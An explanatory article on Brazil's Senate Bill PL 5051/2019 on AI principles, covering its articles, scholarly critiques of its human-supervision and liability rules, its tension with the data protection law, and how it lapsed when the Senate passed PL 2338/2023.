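# Brazil's Senate Bill 5051/2019 on principles for the use of artificial intelligence

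## What is PL 5051/2019, and what does it say?

PL 5051/2019 was a bill in Brazil's Federal Senate that would have set general principles for the use of artificial intelligence (AI). Senator Styvenson Valentim, of the Podemos party in the state of Rio Grande do Norte, introduced it on 16 September 2019. The AI law database entry *Brazil Federal Senate Bill of Law No. 5051, of 2019* (AGORA, 2019) and *Inteligência artificial e regulação*, an article on the bill by the legal scholars Peixoto and Coutinho, both give that date. Most of the bill's seven articles state values or guidelines. The firmest rules are in Article 4, which would have kept AI decision systems auxiliary to human decisions and made a system's "supervisor" liable for damage. The bill never became law. The Senate archived it on 10 December 2024, when it passed a much longer AI bill, PL 2338/2023.

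Brazilian lawyers count it as the country's first bill devoted to AI, though Brazil's data protection law already had a rule on automated decisions. *Panorama da regulação da inteligência artificial no Brasil* (Parentoni, Valentini and Alves, 2020) found no significant proposal to regulate AI in Brazil up to August 2019. Valentim filed two over the next two months.

### How a bill moves through Congress

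Brazil's National Congress has two houses, the Federal Senate and the Chamber of Deputies. PL stands for *projeto de lei*, the ordinary kind of bill, which Congress numbers by year. After a senator files a bill, the Senate's presidency sends it to one or more committees. In each committee, a rapporteur writes a report recommending approval, rejection or a substitute text. Depending on the bill, the full Senate votes on it or the last committee decides on the Senate's behalf.

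A bill that passes one house goes to the other for review, and if both approve it, the president signs or vetoes it. PL 5051/2019 never reached the Chamber, unlike PL 2338/2023, which went there after the Senate approved it, as Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024) reported.

### Brazil in September 2019

When Valentim proposed his bill in September 2019, Brazil's general data protection law, known as the LGPD, was not yet in force. Congress had passed it in August 2018. The law was originally due to take effect after 18 months, in February 2020, but a provisional measure had since moved the date to August 2020.

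Brazil had also endorsed the AI principles that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted in May 2019. Peixoto and Coutinho note that both the OECD principles and the bill include human well-being and transparency. The OECD principles are recommendations to governments and do not bind companies or courts.

Brazil did not yet have a national AI strategy. A 2018 federal decree on digital transformation had mentioned the idea, but the government drew up the strategy during 2019 and 2020, according to the federal gazette, Diário Oficial da União (2021). Parentoni and colleagues describe the public consultation on the strategy as a response to Valentim's bills, and repeat a rumour that the executive wanted to take back the lead on the subject. The 2018 decree is a reason for caution, because it shows that the plan for a strategy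 predated the bills. The consultation closed in March 2020 with few contributions, almost all from academics and research centres. None of the big technology companies took part.

### The senator's reasons

Brazilian bills include a written justification, and Valentim (2019) wrote a little over a page for *Bill of Law No. 5051 of 2019*. He noted that industry and services around the world were already adopting AI, and he expected large gains in productivity and quality. But he argued that adoption also had risks, and that Brazil should not go ahead "recklessly" without a "minimum regulation" to provide guarantees during the transition. He said his aim was to let the technology develop in harmony with the value of human work, not to stop it.

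He then highlighted the parts he cared about most. A human would supervise every AI system, in a way suited to each application, so that the country could have the benefits without the harm from a system's mistakes. That supervisor would always be liable, which he thought would remove any doubt about who pays for damage. Policies to protect and train workers would reduce the technology's side effects. The justification cites no accident, study or foreign law. It ends with a request that fellow senators help improve the text.

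Peixoto and Coutinho see a certain fear of AI in this. They object that Valentim tried to avoid risks, which do not always materialise, instead of looking for ways to help the field develop well. Their criticism is only partly fair, because the justification opens with the gains from AI and describes them as large. But every specific measure it highlights is a safeguard, and none would help anyone build or use AI.

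### The articles

**Article 1** states in one sentence that the law establishes principles for the use of AI in Brazil. Parentoni and colleagues praise the choice of principles over closed rules, arguing that open-ended norms suit a technology that changes quickly and has both high economic potential and serious risks. They cite a 2017 US bill on self-driving cars that took the same approach.

They object that the bill never defines AI. It has no definitions section, though the LGPD, passed a year earlier, has one. The omission matters because the term covers robotics, computer vision, speech recognition and much else, built with different methods. They offer two US bills as models. One has a short definition, covering machine learning and other data processing that makes automated decisions affecting consumers or helps people make such decisions. The other has a long definition that covers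 several kinds of system. They think either would do, as long as lawmakers choose one. They add that Congress also had to choose between one general AI law, separate laws for sectors such as health and education, and a general law of principles with sector laws beneath it.

Peixoto and Coutinho also criticize the bill's lack of a clear definition of AI. Drawing on the legal scholar Rex Martinez, they warn of inept regulation and needless lawsuits, since people use "artificial intelligence" for both phone assistants and weapons of mass destruction. They admit that no universal definition exists, but the OECD had a workable one, which describes AI as a machine that, given objectives set by humans, can make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments, with varying degrees of autonomy. The lack of a clear definition would have mattered most in Article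 4, because its strict rules would have applied to whatever a judge considered AI.

**Article 2** describes AI as a technology developed to serve people and improve human well-being, and lists five foundations for its use:

1. respect for human dignity, freedom, democracy and equality;
2. respect for human rights, plurality and diversity;
3. protection of privacy and personal data;
4. transparency, reliability and the possibility of auditing systems;
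5. human supervision.

Few people would dispute the first four principles as goals, but critics question what they would change. Peixoto and Coutinho note that Brazil's Constitution already protects dignity, liberty, equality and privacy in every activity, and they ask whether the country needed a law to repeat this for AI. Almeida, Zaganelli and Gonçalves (2020), in *Inteligência artificial*, see a worse problem, because they think the principles will be hard to put into practice and that stating them without concrete rules adds to legal uncertainty.

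This is hard to reconcile with the praise from Parentoni and colleagues, and the disagreement is about who fills in the detail. Broad principles work well when a regulator or settled case law makes them more specific over time. PL 5051/2019 created no regulator, and Brazilian courts had little case law on AI in 2019. A developer who wanted to know how much transparency was enough would have found no answer in the bill and had no regulator to ask.

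Parentoni and colleagues go through the foundations one by one and find particular faults. The item on privacy should refer to the LGPD, so that the two laws fit together. On transparency, they argue that the better a system performs, the harder it tends to be to understand how it reached a decision, and that the bill does nothing about this trade-off. They contrast it with the European Union's ethics guidelines of 2019, under which whoever runs a system should document and monitor its decisions and be able to explain, at least minimally, the steps behind them. (Their attack on human supervision concerns Article 4.)

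Parentoni and colleagues' most serious complaint about Article 2 is that it contains nothing on algorithmic bias, by which they mean a system harming a person or group without justification, for example by using gender, race, religion or political preference where it should not. Developers may build in such a bias on purpose, but it can also come from a malfunction or from the data without their knowledge. Parentoni and colleagues consider clear provisions on bias at least as important as the question of human supervision. Article 2 does list "equality" and "diversity", and a court might have applied them to bias. But the bill would have given no one a duty to test a system for bias or to correct it, and that duty is most of what a law can usefully add when bias is unintended.

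**Article 3** aims to promote human work and economic development and to harmonise the two. The subject has particular relevance in Brazil because the Constitution lists protection against automation among workers' rights. Parentoni and colleagues accept that heavy use of AI will cut jobs, even if it creates others, since part of its purpose is to do tasks that people do now. They cite a well-known 2013 estimate that 47% of US jobs were at risk, later work that found well-paid professionals were also exposed, and research on possible benefits. They recommend protecting workers through retraining rather than protecting their existing jobs. Article 3 does not specify which to protect, though the guideline on workers in Article 5 covers both protection and training.

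**Article 5** sets four guidelines for the federal government, the states, the Federal District and the municipalities:

- promote education that prepares people, mentally, emotionally and economically, to live with AI;
- create policies to protect and train workers;
- guarantee that the country adopts AI gradually;
- act proactively in regulating AI applications.

The guideline on gradual adoption drew the most criticism. Parentoni and colleagues, writing in the first months of the pandemic, imagine an experimental AI system that identifies COVID-19 cases faster and more accurately than existing methods. They argue that the guideline would forbid hospitals to use it on a mass scale simply because the introduction would not be gradual. They would prefer minimum standards of safety and reliability that apply whenever a technology is introduced, with society and business setting the pace of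 adoption. Peixoto and Coutinho add that it was too late for gradual adoption anyway, because AI was already in homes, companies and public offices.

There is also a decent case for the guideline. Parentoni and colleagues trace it to the precautionary principle, the idea that the state should act against a possible grave and irreversible harm before science is certain of it. With a slow rollout, faults can come to light while few people are exposed to them. In discussing Article 3, the same critics want new jobs to appear at close to the rate at which old ones vanish, so that workers can move across step by step, and slower adoption is one way to give them that time.

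The COVID-19 example is probably overstated as well. Article 5 contains guidelines for public authorities, without prohibitions or penalties, and the bill never defines "gradual". A hospital network that tried the system in one city and extended it a few weeks later could have called that gradual. A smaller but more likely danger is that an official or judge who already disliked a project could have used the guideline to delay it. The argument that AI was already everywhere shows that the guideline is pointless for existing uses, but the guideline still has some meaning for new ones.

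The guideline on proactive regulation is weak in a different way, because it addresses every level of government without dividing responsibility among them. Parentoni and colleagues ask whether the federal government alone may legislate on AI or shares that power with the states, and what would count as the "local interest" that lets a municipality legislate. They also note that the bill lacks two guidelines they consider important, support for national industry and international cooperation.

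**Article 6** provides that AI applications of public bodies will seek quality and efficiency in the services they offer. This goal is so general that a public body would be unlikely to dispute it. Parentoni and colleagues want more attention to the special rules for the public sector, such as those on procurement, which any AI law would have to respect or amend.

**Article 7** would have brought the law into force 45 days after publication. Parentoni and colleagues call the article useless because 45 days is already the default for Brazilian laws that name no date. They recommend six to twelve months, the usual range for complex Brazilian laws, with no later postponements, and cite the repeated delays of the LGPD as a warning.

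### What is missing

The bill has no definition of AI and no risk levels, so a film recommendation and a medical diagnosis fall under the same principles. Article 4 comes closest to a scale by tying the form of human supervision to the gravity of the decision. The bill creates no regulator and sets no fines. The lawyer Palhares (2023) describes it as a set of principles without specific obligations or sanctions. That is true of every article except Article 4, which would have let victims sue the supervisor. AGORA classes the bill as applying mainly to government and not to the private sector. This is a reasonable reading of Articles 5 and 6, but Article 4 would have applied to private companies too.

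### The companion bill, PL 5691/2019

Five weeks later, Valentim filed another bill that partly addressed some of the gaps. PL 5691/2019 would have created a National Artificial Intelligence Policy to encourage a favourable environment for developing the technology. Peixoto and Coutinho mistakenly date both bills to 16 September. According to the Senate's record of Valentim's *Projeto de Lei n° 5691, de 2019* (2019), he filed it on 24 October 2019 and the Senate formally read it the next day.

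It too had seven articles. According to the summary in the Senado Federal's *Pauta da 16ª Reunião* (2024), a committee agenda, the bill requires AI systems to respect people's autonomy, preserve their privacy, be intelligible, be open to democratic scrutiny and be compatible with social and cultural diversity. Almeida and colleagues report that its guidelines include sustainable and inclusive growth, ethical standards, public and private investment in research, digital entrepreneurship, and exchange between Brazilian and foreign experts and institutions. So Valentim did propose international cooperation and something close to an industrial policy, but in a separate bill.

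The only instruments PL 5691/2019 names are agreements to develop technology, joint programmes between public bodies and private institutions, and existing kinds of funds for science and innovation. Almeida and colleagues object that it doesn't specify how much anyone would invest or what the programmes would be for. The bill also doesn't define AI.

The split also had a practical drawback, because two bills by the same senator, with overlapping principles, moved through the Senate separately for several years. In April 2022 Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2022), a coalition of 51 digital-rights and academic organisations, wrote to the Senate's president asking that senators consider PL 5691/2019 together with PL 5051/2019 and the other AI bills, because they overlapped so much.

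## What would Article 4 have required, and who would have paid for damage?

Article 4 consists of a main sentence and two paragraphs, each with its own rule. In the English translation of Valentim's bill, they are as follows:

- AI decision systems "will always be auxiliary to human decision-making".
- The type of human supervision must be "compatible with the type, severity, and implications of the decision".
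- Civil liability for damage from the use of an AI system falls on "its supervisor".

Parentoni and colleagues consider Article 4 the most controversial article in the bill and the easiest to criticize. They grant that it looks sensible at first, because someone would always be watching the system and answer for it if it failed. But they argue that it fits badly with how AI systems work in practice.

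### Systems that decide alone

Parentoni and colleagues sort AI systems by how far they intervene in a decision:

- Some only inform. A phone's voice assistant lists the nearest restaurants, and the user picks one.
- Some advise. Medical software analyses a patient's condition and suggests treatments, and the doctor decides.
- Some decide alone. Online banking software sets and resets customers' credit limits without anyone's involvement, and a self-driving car steers itself.

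The first rule would have changed little for systems that inform or advise, which are already auxiliary. But Parentoni and colleagues argue that it would have made systems that decide alone unviable in Brazil, while other countries allow and even encourage them within limits. It would also have defeated the purpose of some of these systems, which is to take over unhealthy or dangerous work from people. It would also have ruled out a safeguard that some scholars recommend, in which one AI system monitors another and prevents its failures without human intervention.

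They add that restricting a technology without first studying the impact contradicts Brazil's Economic Freedom Law of 2019. This argument is weaker because one ordinary law cannot prevent Congress from passing another.

Parentoni and colleagues accept that some decisions are important enough to reserve for people, such as those in public procurement. Officials there must justify their decisions and answer for them, so AI should only inform or advise. Peixoto and Coutinho take a similar view of the courts. A judge cannot delegate the power to judge, so for now AI can only assist, and they think society should debate the matter at length before changing that. These critics therefore accept the first rule for certain decisions but reject applying it to every AI system.

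### How much the proportionality rule helps

The second rule, on the form of supervision, might answer the objection, depending on how a court read it.

On a strict reading, "always" applies to the whole article, so a person must take every decision, and the second rule only adjusts how much care that person owes. A bank employee could approve a small change to a credit limit after a quick look, but would have to review a mortgage refusal carefully. Software that changed credit limits by itself would be illegal, however small the change.

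On a looser reading, the form of supervision can vary, and nobody needs to approve individual decisions when little is at stake. The bank's staff could set the criteria, check a sample of results each month and deal with complaints. The software would still be "auxiliary" in the sense that it applied a policy that people had chosen and could change.

The wording gives some support to each reading. "Always" is hard to reconcile with the looser one, but the second rule refers to a decision "submitted to" AI systems, which suggests that a system may sometimes decide. Valentim's justification also favours the looser reading, since in it he promises supervision suited to each application and denies wanting to hold back the technology. Peixoto and Coutinho say the bill forbids decisions by AI itself, yet they also think the second rule fits their view that the right degree of human involvement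 depends on what a system does.

The looser reading seems to me closer to what Valentim wanted, and it would have allowed the bank's software. It helps much less with the self-driving car. The second rule ties supervision to the gravity of the decision, and a car's decisions can kill, so the car would need close supervision. But a car may have to brake or swerve in a fraction of a second, and no one can approve that in advance. Developers would also have had no regulator to ask, so they couldn't have known which reading would prevail until a court ruled.

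### Whether supervision prevents errors

Valentim's justification assumes that human supervision keeps a system's mistakes from causing harm, which is not obvious.

Peixoto and Coutinho describe a 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues that compared an algorithm with New York City judges who decided whether to release defendants before trial between 2008 and 2013. The algorithm used the same information that the judges had, which was the defendant's criminal record and the alleged crime. It would have cut crime by 24.7% with the same share of defendants in jail, or could have jailed 41.9% fewer people with the same level of crime. In the second case, it would have jailed 40.8% fewer African Americans and 44.6% fewer Hispanics.

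These are estimates of what would have happened, because the algorithm did not release anyone. The study also compared judges with an algorithm, and did not test how well judges correct an algorithm's mistakes. It is still a problem for the first rule, because if a system decides better than people do on average, a person with the last word can make the results worse by overruling it in the wrong cases.

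Supervisors need information to check a system's output against, enough time to check it, and the authority to reject it. A doctor who examines the patient may have information that the software lacks, and can see that a suggested treatment makes no sense. A bank employee who sees only a name and a proposed credit limit has nothing to compare the limit with. Article 4 would have required none of this explicitly, though a court might have read some of it into the second rule. The threat of liability would have given supervisors a reason to check carefully, but not the information they need to find mistakes.

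### The conflict with the data protection law

Brazilians had already debated human involvement in automated decisions in connection with Article 20 of the LGPD. That article gives people the right to request a review of decisions based solely on automated processing of their personal data, if the decisions affect their interests. It covers profiling for purposes such as credit, consumption and work.

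The original law of 14 August 2018 required the review to be "by a natural person", meaning a human being rather than a company or a machine. *Tabela Comparativa*, a comparison of the law's successive versions by the law firm Machado Meyer, shows that Provisional Measure 869, which the president issued in December 2018, dropped those words. Provisional measures take effect at once but lapse unless Congress approves them.

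In 2019, Congress approved the text that became Law 13.853, with a new paragraph restoring human review of automated decisions. The data protection authority would have regulated this duty, taking into account the nature and size of the organisation and the volume of data processing. President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the paragraph on 8 July 2019, the date of the law. In the veto message, the Presidência da República's *Mensagem nº 288, de 8 de julho de 2019* (2019), he argued that human review of every automated decision would make many companies' business models unworkable, especially those of startups. He also expected it to interfere with credit risk analysis and reduce the supply of credit, which would affect inflation and monetary policy.

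The argument about startups is not very convincing, because the paragraph required the authority to consider an organisation's size. The authority could have asked less of a small company than of a large bank. The argument about credit is stronger, since lenders make many automated decisions and large lenders could not have counted on lighter rules.

Civil society groups asked Congress to overturn at least three of the nine vetoes to the law, including this one, according to Congresso em Foco's *Propostas sobre proteção de dados pessoais são debatidas no Congresso*. Congress voted on this veto on 2 October 2019. In the debate, the deputy Aguinaldo Ribeiro stressed that the paragraph would only help people who felt wronged and asked for a review. People from the financial sector had complained to him about the cost, but he did not think it unreasonable to have a human look at such a case.

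Forty senators voted against the veto and 15 for it, according to the transcript of the Congresso Nacional. Overturning a veto takes at least 41 senators and 257 deputies, as the state technology company Serpro explains in *Congresso aprecia veto sobre revisão de decisões automatizadas* (2019). The guarantee of human review thus failed by one vote in the Senate, and a company may now use one machine to review the decision of another.

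Valentim had introduced PL 5051/2019 sixteen days before that vote. Parentoni and colleagues conclude that his bill contradicts Article 20 because it would have required human supervision when the LGPD had just stopped requiring human review.

A company could have obeyed both Article 4 and the LGPD by having people review automated decisions, since the LGPD allows a machine to do the review but doesn't require it, so "contradicts" is a little strong. The main tension is with Article 20 of the LGPD, which is written on the assumption that companies may lawfully make decisions by automated means alone, and gives people a remedy afterwards. The strict reading of Article 4 would have made such decisions illegal, leaving Article 20 with almost nothing to apply to. On the looser reading, the two laws could have worked side by side.

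The bill also would not have restored the lost guarantee of human review. It would not have amended Article 20, and it gave nobody a right to request a review. Article 4 concerns the supervision of a system, which can happen before or during its use, while Article 20 lets an individual challenge a decision already made. Under the looser reading of Article 4, a bank might have complied by checking a monthly sample of decisions and still sent a customer's complaint to another machine. Under the strict reading, a person would have made the original decision, which would have been better for the customer than the old guarantee. Article 4 was also broader than Article 20 in that it covered decision systems that use no personal data.

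### Who is the supervisor?

The third rule depends on a word that the bill never defines. Parentoni and colleagues show how much trouble this would have caused.

In one example, a team writes software, but each programmer has a specific task and none knows the whole project in detail. It is unclear which of them supervises the software. If the developer licenses it to another company, the supervisor could be the developer or the company that uses it every day.

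With a phone assistant, the supervisor could be the manufacturer, which developed the system, or the owner, whose requests and preferences shape how the assistant behaves. If the owner sells the phone, the buyer may become the supervisor. A self-driving car has thousands of components from different manufacturers, so the possible supervisors include each of those manufacturers, the company that assembles the car, the dealer and the user. A car that works for services such as Uber may have many users in a day.

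The justification narrows the choice unhelpfully, by referring to a *human* supervisor. If a court took this literally, the supervisor would be an individual and not a company. Peixoto and Coutinho point out that a consumer who used a faulty product might then have to pay for the damage it caused, which is the reverse of how consumer law works. They add that the supervisor might instead be an employee who operated the system at work, who would be the person least able to bear the loss.

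Existing law would probably have softened the second result. Under Brazil's Civil Code, employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit at work, even if the employers did nothing wrong. A victim could have tried to sue the company on that basis. But the bill contains no rule on whether the supervisor's liability replaces other people's or adds to it, and a company would have had a strong incentive to argue that only the supervisor was liable.

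There is a good argument for naming one liable person. An injured pedestrian cannot easily find out whether a sensor, a line of code or poor maintenance caused a crash, and may have to sue several companies that blame each other. If the law names one defendant, the pedestrian gets paid first and the companies can divide the cost later. That defendant also has a strong reason to prevent accidents. Parentoni and colleagues acknowledge this incentive and add that AI may create risks large enough to justify stricter liability.

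The argument only works if everyone knows in advance who is liable, and if that person can pay and has some control over the system. A car manufacturer usually meets these conditions, as does a bank that runs its own credit software, but a passenger doesn't. Valentim wanted to remove doubt about who pays, but the word "supervisor" would have created doubt about who counted as one.

The lawyer De Conti (2022) proposed a different answer in *Parecer sobre a Normatização de Inteligência Artificial (IA) no Brasil*, submitted to the experts whom the Senate had asked to draft a new text. He would treat each AI system as a legal person, like a company, with capital set aside only for compensation. A victim would claim against that capital first. If it ran out, the company that created the system would pay, and could recover the money from the designers if they were at fault. Victims would know where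 to claim first, and the money would be set aside before any accident. But compulsory insurance could provide the same money without making software a legal person, and after a serious accident the victim would still end up suing the company.

### Strict or fault-based liability

The third rule also leaves open what a victim would have to prove. Under fault-based liability, the victim must show that the defendant acted wrongly, for example by being careless. Under strict liability, the victim only has to show that the system caused the damage.

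Brazilian law already has both fault-based and strict liability. Fault is the general rule in the Civil Code, whose Article 927 requires anyone who causes damage through an unlawful act to repair it. The victim has to show unlawful conduct, damage and a causal link between them. The same article imposes strict liability when a law provides for it or when the defendant's normal activity is inherently risky for others.

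The Consumer Defence Code of 1990 goes further by making manufacturers and importers liable for damage from defective products, and service providers liable for damage from defective services, without proof of fault. Injured bystanders can use these rules too. A manufacturer avoids liability by proving that the product had no defect, that it did not put the product on the market, or that the consumer or a third party was solely to blame.

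The victims in most of these examples could have sought compensation even without PL 5051/2019. Someone whose phone assistant caused damage through a defect could sue the manufacturer, and so could a pedestrian hit by a defective self-driving car. A bank customer could bring a claim under consumer law's rules on services. The gaps are mainly in cases outside consumer law, such as a dispute between a factory and its software supplier, where the victim might have to prove fault in a system that is hard to inspect.

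The third rule has two plausible meanings. It may create a new kind of strict liability, since it doesn't mention fault and Valentim wrote that the supervisor would "always" be liable. Or it may only identify the defendant and leave the rest to the Civil Code, in which case a careful supervisor would normally owe nothing unless the activity was risky by nature. Parentoni and colleagues ask whether the rule could impose liability for every kind of damage in every context when the text doesn't expressly provide for it. I think a judge who read the justification would lean towards strict liability, but one who read only the article could reasonably decide that the Civil Code's ordinary rules apply.

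Peixoto and Coutinho list several other approaches from the legal literature. Some scholars would make manufacturers and developers strictly liable because they create the risk, others because they are well placed to compensate the victim. Under another approach, owners or users would be liable for the machine roughly as if it were a person acting for them. Peixoto and Coutinho also cite Brazilian jurists who think the Constitution and general liability law can deal with new technologies without a special statute for each one. Peixoto and Coutinho themselves prefer rules on good practice in testing, verifying, controlling and securing AI systems during development and use.

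### Harm that nobody could foresee

The choice between strict and fault-based liability matters most when everyone has been careful. Parentoni and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that has passed more than ten thousand hours of tests, in controlled conditions and on city streets, and meets the strictest safety standards of its time. The wind blows a shopper's plastic bag in front of the car, which mistakes the bag for a child, swerves and causes an accident.

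They call this *emergent behaviour*, meaning that a system acts in a way its developers did not program and could not have predicted at reasonable cost. It can happen without a broken part, negligence or too little testing. It can also arise when devices from different manufacturers interact, as in a "smart city", even if each one works perfectly.

Parentoni and colleagues doubt that the supervisor should pay in such cases. Developers might keep useful products off the market if the expected profit did not cover a remote risk, or might charge much more for them. Endless testing for improbable events would delay products that could do a lot of good. They suggest that the victim will probably get no compensation when no causal link connects the damage to a responsible person, though they recognise how contentious this is when someone has been physically hurt.

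This seems to confuse foreseeability with causation. Whether anyone could have foreseen the accident matters for fault, but in the example the car plainly caused the accident by swerving, so under strict liability the victim could recover even if nobody could have foreseen it. In a consumer case, the question would be whether the car was defective, which depends on the safety that people can legitimately expect. A court might well decide that a car should not crash because of a plastic bag. The manufacturer could reply that nobody could have discovered the problem when it sold the car, but Brazilian lawyers disagree about whether that is a defence.

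The economic argument is also incomplete, because the victim bears the cost of the accident if the developer is excused. A manufacturer can insure itself and spread the cost over thousands of cars, which an injured pedestrian cannot do. This is a reason to make the manufacturer pay even when it did nothing wrong. If insurance became too expensive, the worry about delayed products would justify a cap on the amount or a shared compensation fund.

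Under PL 5051/2019, the result would again have depended on who counted as the "supervisor", a word the bill did not define. If the supervisor was the manufacturer and liability was strict, the victim would have had a strong claim. If it was the person in the car, an ordinary user could have been liable for an accident that ten thousand hours of expert testing had failed to predict.

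## How did the Senate handle the bill, and why did it lapse?

PL 5051/2019 spent more than five years in the Senate without a vote of its own. From May 2021 its progress depended on other AI bills, and it lapsed when senators passed one of them.

### The hearing that never took place

Both of Valentim's bills were before the Senate's science and technology committee (CCT) by the end of 2019. On 10 December, Senator Rogério Carvalho of the Workers' Party, the rapporteur of PL 5691/2019, asked the committee to hold a joint public hearing on the bills. The committee agreed on 12 February 2020, according to the Senado Federal's record of the request, *Requerimento da Comissão de Ciência, Tecnologia, Inovação, Comunicação e Informática n° 79* (2019).

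Brazil confirmed its first case of COVID-19 two weeks later, which probably explains part of the delay that followed. The committee never held the hearing, and on 24 March 2022 it approved a second request from Carvalho, this time to cancel the hearing. That decision affected only PL 5691/2019, because PL 5051/2019 had already moved to a different legislative track.

A hearing would have been the obvious place to get the help with the text that Valentim had asked for.

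Valentim's other bill, PL 5691/2019, got a little further in committee. Carvalho recommended approving it, with one amendment, on 13 April 2022. The committee put it on the agenda for 29 June, but then took it off so that Carvalho could re-examine it.

### Two newer bills

Two other members of Congress had meanwhile proposed general AI laws. Deputy Eduardo Bismarck, of the Democratic Labour Party in Ceará, proposed PL 21/2020, which the Chamber passed on 29 September 2021. Senator Veneziano Vital do Rêgo, of the MDB party in Paraíba, introduced PL 872/2021 on 12 March 2021.

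At first, PL 872/2021 moved much faster than Valentim's bill. The Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 872, de 2021* (2021), the official record of the bill, shows that on 25 May 2021 the Senate's presidency sent it to the full Senate without a committee stage. The presidency put it on the next day's agenda and chose Senator Eduardo Gomes as rapporteur.

Valentim responded the same day with Request 1593/2021, in which he asked the Senate to consider PL 872/2021 and PL 5051/2019 jointly. The timing suggests he feared that if the Senate passed the newer bill alone, his own could lapse without anyone examining it.

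Senators filed 17 amendments to PL 872/2021 by the 26 May deadline, the last of which was Valentim's. Others concerned risk assessment, transparency, employment policy and incentives for startups. The Senate took the bill off the agenda that day, and on 27 May it approved a request for a debate on it. Gomes and 22 other senators had signed the request, including members of the Workers' Party and Flávio Bolsonaro, a son of the president at the time.

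The Senate held the debate on PL 872/2021 remotely on 16 July 2021. It used a thematic session, a format for discussion rather than voting, so that senators could examine the bill before deciding on it. The bill did not return to the agenda afterwards. In October, Senator Rodrigo Cunha asked for the science committee to examine it as well, which would have given it the committee stage it had skipped.

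In November 2021 a pro-business caucus in Congress, the Frente Parlamentar Mista do Empreendedorismo, wrote to the Senate asking it to start work on PL 21/2020 and approve it.

The Senate formally read PL 21/2020 on 3 February 2022, as the Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 21, de 2020* (2020) records. On the same day the presidency ordered joint consideration of all three bills, citing Valentim's request from eight months earlier, although he had asked to join only two. This gave his bill some protection against being overtaken, but it was now competing with one that the Chamber had already passed.

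### The Commission of Jurists

Two weeks later, on 17 February 2022, the Senate's president, Rodrigo Pacheco, created a Commission of Jurists, known as CJSUBIA. It was to help draft a substitute text for PL 5051/2019, PL 21/2020 and PL 872/2021 (Senado Federal, 2022).

The commission wrote a new text because Pacheco had asked for one, rather than for a choice among the three bills or corrections to each. A substitute is a normal way to combine overlapping bills, and it let the experts add whatever all three lacked. But it meant that from February 2022 the Senate was treating PL 5051/2019 mainly as material for another text.

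Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a justice of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired the commission, the law professor Laura Schertel Mendes was its rapporteur, and its deadline was 120 days (Palhares, 2022, *Senado Federal instala comissão de juristas para elaborar o projeto de regulação*). Palhares dates the commission's creation to 30 March, but that was the date of its first meeting, at which it approved its rules and work plan.

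The commission held four public hearings, on 28 and 29 April and 12 and 13 May 2022, each with three panels. An international seminar on 9 and 10 June added seven panels. People could also submit written opinions. De Conti, whose proposal to make AI systems legal persons is discussed under Article 4, sent his on 28 June. He criticized each of the three bills and then offered his own wording, much as Pacheco had asked the commission to do.

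The commission approved its final report on 1 December 2022, about eight months after its first meeting and roughly twice the time Palhares says it was allowed. It delivered the report to Pacheco on 6 December. Two days later the Senate attached it to the three bills and published it in a supplement of more than 900 pages.

Some companies thought the process was still too quick. In February 2023 the software industry association ABES and another business group asked the Senate not to vote on the proposal before a broad public consultation. ABES sent detailed comments in March.

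### How the draft became PL 2338/2023

In May 2023, Pacheco introduced the jurists' draft as a new bill, PL 2338/2023, although the commission's mandate implied that a senator or committee could propose it as a substitute for one of the three existing bills. According to a June 2024 report to the Senate's AI committee, his bill used the draft "to a large extent" and became the centre of the Senate's discussions on AI.

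Because the new text had its own bill number, the older bills, including PL 5051/2019, became redundant once senators preferred it. If the Senate had put the new text into PL 5051/2019 instead, the long bill it passed in 2024 would have kept that number and Valentim's name as author, even with almost none of his wording left. The lapse of PL 5051/2019 is therefore weak evidence of what senators thought of its individual rules.

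Using a Senate bill instead of PL 21/2020 also gave the Senate an advantage. Under Brazil's Constitution, if the second house amends a bill, the amendments go back to the house where the bill began. The Senate will therefore decide on the Chamber's changes to PL 2338/2023, whereas the Chamber would have decided on the Senate's changes to PL 21/2020.

### The Temporary Committee on AI

On 15 August 2023, the Senate approved a temporary committee for AI bills, the CTIA, according to RedeGN's *Marco regulatório da inteligência artificial no Brasil*. The next day the presidency joined six bills and sent them there: PL 2338/2023, Valentim's PL 5691/2019, a newer bill on AI images and recordings of dead people, and the three bills that the jurists had studied.

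This brought Valentim's two bills together. The digital-rights coalition had asked for that in April 2022, and Senator Carlos Portinho had formally requested it in June, but his request lapsed at the end of the legislature, the four-year term of Congress. A new request from Senator Jorge Kajuru in July 2023 succeeded.

The committee assigned the bills to Eduardo Gomes on 23 August and held ten hearings between 17 October and 1 November 2023. The first was about the jurists' report, and Mendes was among the speakers. Later hearings covered subjects such as health, employment, elections and cybercrime.

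The hearing on 26 October came closest to the concerns of PL 5051/2019, covering regulation through principles, liability, automated decisions and human supervision. The Senate invited Leonardo Parentoni, a leading critic of Article 4 and lead author of the long critique of Valentim's bill, as one of ten speakers. But this was four years after Valentim proposed the bill, and Pacheco's bill was by then the main text.

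On 21 February 2024 the presidency added four bills from that year, which brought the total to ten. Senado Federal minutes show that the committee then scheduled a preliminary report on all of them. The bills ranged from general AI laws to a change in the Penal Code:

| Bill | Author | Subject | Result in the Senate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PL 5051/2019 | Styvenson Valentim | Principles for AI | Lapsed |
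| PL 5691/2019 | Styvenson Valentim | National AI policy | Lapsed |
| PL 21/2020 | Eduardo Bismarck | Principles and guidelines for AI | Lapsed |
| PL 872/2021 | Veneziano Vital do Rêgo | Ethical framework for AI | Lapsed |
| PL 2338/2023 | Rodrigo Pacheco | General AI law | Passed |
| PL 3592/2023 | Rodrigo Cunha | Images and audio of dead people | Lapsed |
| PL 145/2024 | Chico Rodrigues | AI in advertising | Separated, June 2024 |
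| PL 146/2024 | Chico Rodrigues | AI in crimes against honour and false identity | Separated, June 2024 |
| PL 210/2024 | Marcos do Val | Principles for AI | Lapsed |
| PL 266/2024 | Veneziano Vital do Rêgo | AI to assist doctors, lawyers and judges | Lapsed |

Senator Chico Rodrigues had his two bills removed from the group on 26 June 2024, so they did not lapse with the others. They would have amended specific points of existing codes, which made them easier to treat separately. Removing PL 5051/2019 would have been much harder to justify, because it dealt with the same subject as the main bill.

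### Gomes's reports

Gomes presented his report on 7 June 2024. He recommended approving PL 2338/2023 in the form of a substitute text and declaring all the other bills prejudiced, meaning they would lapse without their own vote. He presented revised versions on five later dates, the last on 5 December. The revisions changed the main text but kept the recommendation on PL 5051/2019.

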